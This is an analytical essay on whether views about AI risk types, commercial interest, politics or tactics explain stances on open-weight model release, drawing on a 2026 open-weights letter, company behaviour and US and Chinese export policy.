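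Only authors who have stated both how they divide AI risk and whether they support releasing weights can be used to test the rule. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that Toner criticises, states only the second, calling it irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. That position looks misuse-based, but counting the argument for it as a division of risk would guarantee that the rule fits.

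Unlike Pope, who ranked the risks but took no position on weights, Eliezer Yudkowsky has a clear stance. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes him as calling open-sourcing "just sheer catastrophe", but the quoted remark doesn't compare takeover with other dangers. If he puts takeover first, as seems likely, the rule makes no prediction about him either. Casper and colleagues warn that some models might enable serious misuse if open, and that others might concentrate power if closed, but a paper with many authors can't show how each of them weighs the two risks.

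### Survey evidence

Researchers could avoid these problems by asking everyone the same questions in a survey. No widely known survey seems to have covered both how respondents divide AI risk and whether they support open release, so the correlation between the two has probably not been measured.

The closest substitute is *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which sorts research papers by how they relate two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, and compares the themes they discuss. Openness and security was the only theme whose share of papers differed significantly between the groups. Many papers discussed openness in terms of misuse and staged release, while some of those that tried to connect the communities also discussed who controls AI and who can afford it. This suggests that researchers' concerns affect how they discuss openness. It doesn't show that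 those concerns determine whether they support releasing model weights, because the study counted themes in papers and did not survey people about how likely they think the risks are or which policies they support.

A useful survey would ask respondents how likely they think each kind of catastrophe is, how releasing model weights would affect each, and whether they would support releasing a model of a stated ability. It should also ask how much risk they will accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that even for models too weak to be dangerous, whether the benefits of release outweigh the added risk depends on the decision-maker's risk tolerance.

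Such a survey needn't be large. Researchers would need about 85 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2. They could check whether the risk a person considers largest predicts their stance as well as the full calculation does. If the full calculation did much better, beliefs about the effects of release would matter more than they do under the simple rule.

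### Kimi K3 and the threat of restrictions

Alternatively, people may support whichever policy serves their employer's commercial interests and choose their arguments to match. Companies rarely publish a risk split, but a dispute in July 2026 made many of them take a public position on open weights.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The day before the release, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that people in Washington had already been talking for weeks about a coming White House move on Chinese open models.

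Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that officials had considered several restrictions the year before. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Security agencies considered an official warning, and the Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its supply-chain powers. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation stopped all these plans, but some of those officials had since left, and Kimi K3 revived the idea of restrictions.

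The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but that as of June 2026 the government had not done so because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. According to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, senior officials debated sanctions and trade bans after Kimi K3 appeared, then backed off for the time being when Silicon Valley objected.

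### The July letter

The best-known objection was an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying to train them, create competition, and let customers keep control of their data and tools. The point about control had become more concrete on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Fable 5. Access did not return until 1 July.

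The signatories accept that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to what attackers have, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They ask the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique.

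The letter doesn't divide AI risk into types. It discusses cyberattacks but doesn't mention biological weapons or AI takeover, and the concentration it describes is mostly the milder, commercial kind. It also doesn't commit signatories, including companies, to publishing any of their models.

Counts of the signatories differ because companies kept joining. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25, including Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI, Google or Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 28 July, eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) counted more than 50. PPC Land gives 77 as of 24 July, but its list includes Google and OpenAI, so it must describe a later version. Willison reported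 235 on 2 August, and the copy on Microsoft's website has 273.

### Why sellers of closed models signed

Many signatories had a clear commercial reason to sign. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks. According to a congressional report cited in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when accessed through an API.

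That price difference should have made OpenAI and Google want restrictions, since cheap open models compete with what they sell. This fits their initial absence but not their later signatures. They may have signed because they lost nothing by signing and staying out had become embarrassing. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, had just accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI had also published gpt-oss, and Google has its own cloud business.

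Signing the letter has not made the leading laboratories much more open. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that they don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Withholding those models is better evidence of their priorities than signing the letter, although a company could also withhold old models because it thinks they are still dangerous.

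A company's signature is also little evidence of what its employees think. Four days after the letter's date, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a petition asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Sutskever. People can want to slow frontier AI development and still support open weights, so Pachocki wasn't necessarily contradicting his employer, but neither document shows how he would divide the risks.

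### Why Anthropic did not sign

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still depend on selling closed models. That shared interest can't explain why only Anthropic refused to sign the open-weights letter. Even Amazon, which State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) calls Anthropic's largest investor, signed it. Amodei's stated reason, that he rejects the letter's claims about safeguards and defence, distinguishes Anthropic from OpenAI and Google.

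A more detailed commercial account could still explain the stance. Anthropic has no cloud business comparable to Google's and no open model comparable to gpt-oss, so it may lose more from open competition. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies, but Anthropic opposed one. That is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, but he made the statement after critics had accused the company of seeking protection, when supporting a ban would have hurt the company.

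Anthropic has taken other positions that hurt its business. In February the Pentagon blacklisted it after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This makes it more believable that the company would accept criticism for a view it actually holds, though a reputation for caution may also attract customers.

Private lobbying would be a better test of stance than public letters. One of Axios's unnamed sources said that leading AI laboratories "or their allies" had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models, but didn't say which laboratories. If records showed that a signatory had asked for a ban, its signature would no longer count as evidence of its stance, and if Anthropic had asked for one, Amodei's denial would be false.

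### Meta and companies that publish when they are behind

Commercial interest can also change while a company's leaders stay the same. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters, and promoted it as an alternative to closed systems. In 2025 it backed away from publishing its best models. But in July 2026 it was among the first 25 signatories of the letter, and in August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer.

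According to Singh in *Knowledge Nugget*, Muse Glimmer is a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, and can run on a single consumer graphics chip. Unlike the licence on Meta's earlier models, its Apache 2.0 licence doesn't forbid military use. Meta has therefore become more permissive about how people may use its open weights, but less willing to promise to publish its most capable models.

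Meta's record fits a capability threshold, where a company publishes weaker models and withholds dangerous ones. It also fits a business that wants developers to use its small models and plans to charge for the large ones. The business explanation would fit better if Meta withheld a model that independent testers found harmless, or that a rival had already matched with open weights, because safety would then be a poor reason to keep it private.

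Several other companies have been most open when trying to catch up. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes Chinese developers as "fast followers" that gave up revenue in return for trust and worldwide adoption. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that Amazon released its first open-weight model only after Chinese models had become popular with American developers. An analyst quoted there says that open models may bring work to a company's cloud services and hardware, but that lasting revenue from them is uncertain.

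Nvidia's change of chief executive is a small test of whether a company's policy depends on its leader. Jensen Huang, who led the letter, resigned as chief executive in November. By December Nvidia was planning to expand its Nemotron family of open models, but a few weeks is too short a time to tell whether the policy will last. If it does last under new leadership, Nvidia's interests as a chip seller will explain its position better than Huang's personal beliefs do.

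### What governments have done

The United States has not restricted the use of Chinese open models. In November officials were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose which ones they use, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The administration did issue rules that month to limit China's remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Those rules are close to what Amodei had asked for, since they restrict the means of training a powerful model without affecting who may download one.

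The Republican sponsors of the congressional report that Uren describes, also from November, fear that American companies will become dependent on Chinese models. One of its main recommendations is to build up America's own open-weight models. Amodei also fears Chinese power, but his concern is that China could secretly build a military model. More American open models could reduce commercial dependence on China, but they would do nothing to stop that.

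American testing policy is harder to explain by fear of misuse. In August the White House gave AI companies a framework for voluntary testing before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua based on American media. The framework covered closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities but left out American open-weight models, which might be included later if their abilities improved sharply. Someone mainly worried about misuse would want to test open models at least as carefully, because nobody can recall them. A government that wanted to help American developers compete with China would have a reason to exempt open models.

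China has moved towards restricting the release of weights. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights and core technology of some large models. The rules would apply to a model that used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best on any of several measures. ChinaTalk says no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, but Kimi K3 and three others had exceeded the size threshold.

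China's draft AI export controls don't cover technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the controls take effect. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, consultation ran until 15 November, and the controls would not cover access through an API. An interim requirement to register exports took effect immediately, but Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

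In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. If so, the Chinese government agrees with supporters of release that publishing weights gives power to other people, and opposes publishing them for that reason.

### Political outlook

A person's politics may determine their stance whatever they think about AI. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions on open models would threaten innovation and liberty, and that this danger currently outweighs any security risk. A libertarian could make the same case about many technologies without estimating the chance of an AI takeover.

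Two think tanks with free-market politics can still disagree about how much testing release requires. The Manhattan Institute also favours competition, but it proposes that laboratories publish capable models on a regular schedule, and only if the models have passed independent risk evaluations. In return, the laboratories would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

Politics might also shape both the risk split and the stance. A person who distrusts governments is likely to worry that a government will use AI to dominate its citizens, and is also likely to dislike government bans. The two views would then correlate in a survey even if neither caused the other.

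Researchers could compare people who have similar politics but divide the risk differently, to see whether they disagree about release. An experiment would be more convincing. Half the participants, chosen at random, would read new evidence that one danger is larger than they thought, such as a trial in which AI helped novices make a virus. If their support for release fell compared with the other half's, the split would have some effect of its own. The evidence would have to be about the size of the danger and not the effect of open weights. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell which of the two had changed people's support.

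### Tactics

Some public stances are decisions about where to spend effort. Greenblatt leans towards thinking release does good and Alexander expects a ban eventually, but both refuse to campaign. Their neutrality would be misleading if they hadn't explained it. Alexander says most AI safety organisations have also stayed quietly neutral. Some may have no view, while others may be saving their influence for something they consider more important.

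Tactics can also make someone sound more supportive than they are. In his 2016 email, which Willison also reproduces, Sutskever defended sharing everything for the time being because it helped OpenAI recruit, even though he saw danger in sharing. OpenAI's public commitment to openness was therefore a poor guide to how he saw the risks.

Researchers could ask people in a confidential survey whether they would release model weights if the decision were theirs alone and nobody would learn of it. Comparing their answers with their public positions would show how much tactics matter. The survey could also test Toner's suspicion that some people who fear takeover talk about terrorism instead. If she is right, tactics distort how people say they divide AI risk as well as their stated position on release.

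### When the stance comes first

People may also decide whether they like open models first and then find risk estimates that justify the decision. Someone who has spent years contributing to open-source software has a motive to doubt that open models could help kill millions of people, and someone who works for a closed laboratory has a motive to believe it.

The order of publication helps only a little in judging whether an author's reasons came before their stance. Amodei published his ranking in January 2026, six months before the dispute over the letter, so he didn't invent it for that dispute. But Anthropic was already selling closed models by then. Alexander's change of position is stronger evidence that reasons can come first, since he publicly dropped an objection after learning that AI depended more on computing power than he had assumed.

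The best test of whether the risk split explains an author's stance is a condition the author states in advance. Greenblatt stated one when he set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If the split explains his stance, he should start opposing new releases at that level once he thinks AI has passed the threshold, unless something else important has changed. Amodei has said that tests should decide whether open models are more dangerous. If a highly capable open model passed demanding cyber, biological and alignment tests and he still opposed its release, his stance would depend on something other than the reasons he has given.
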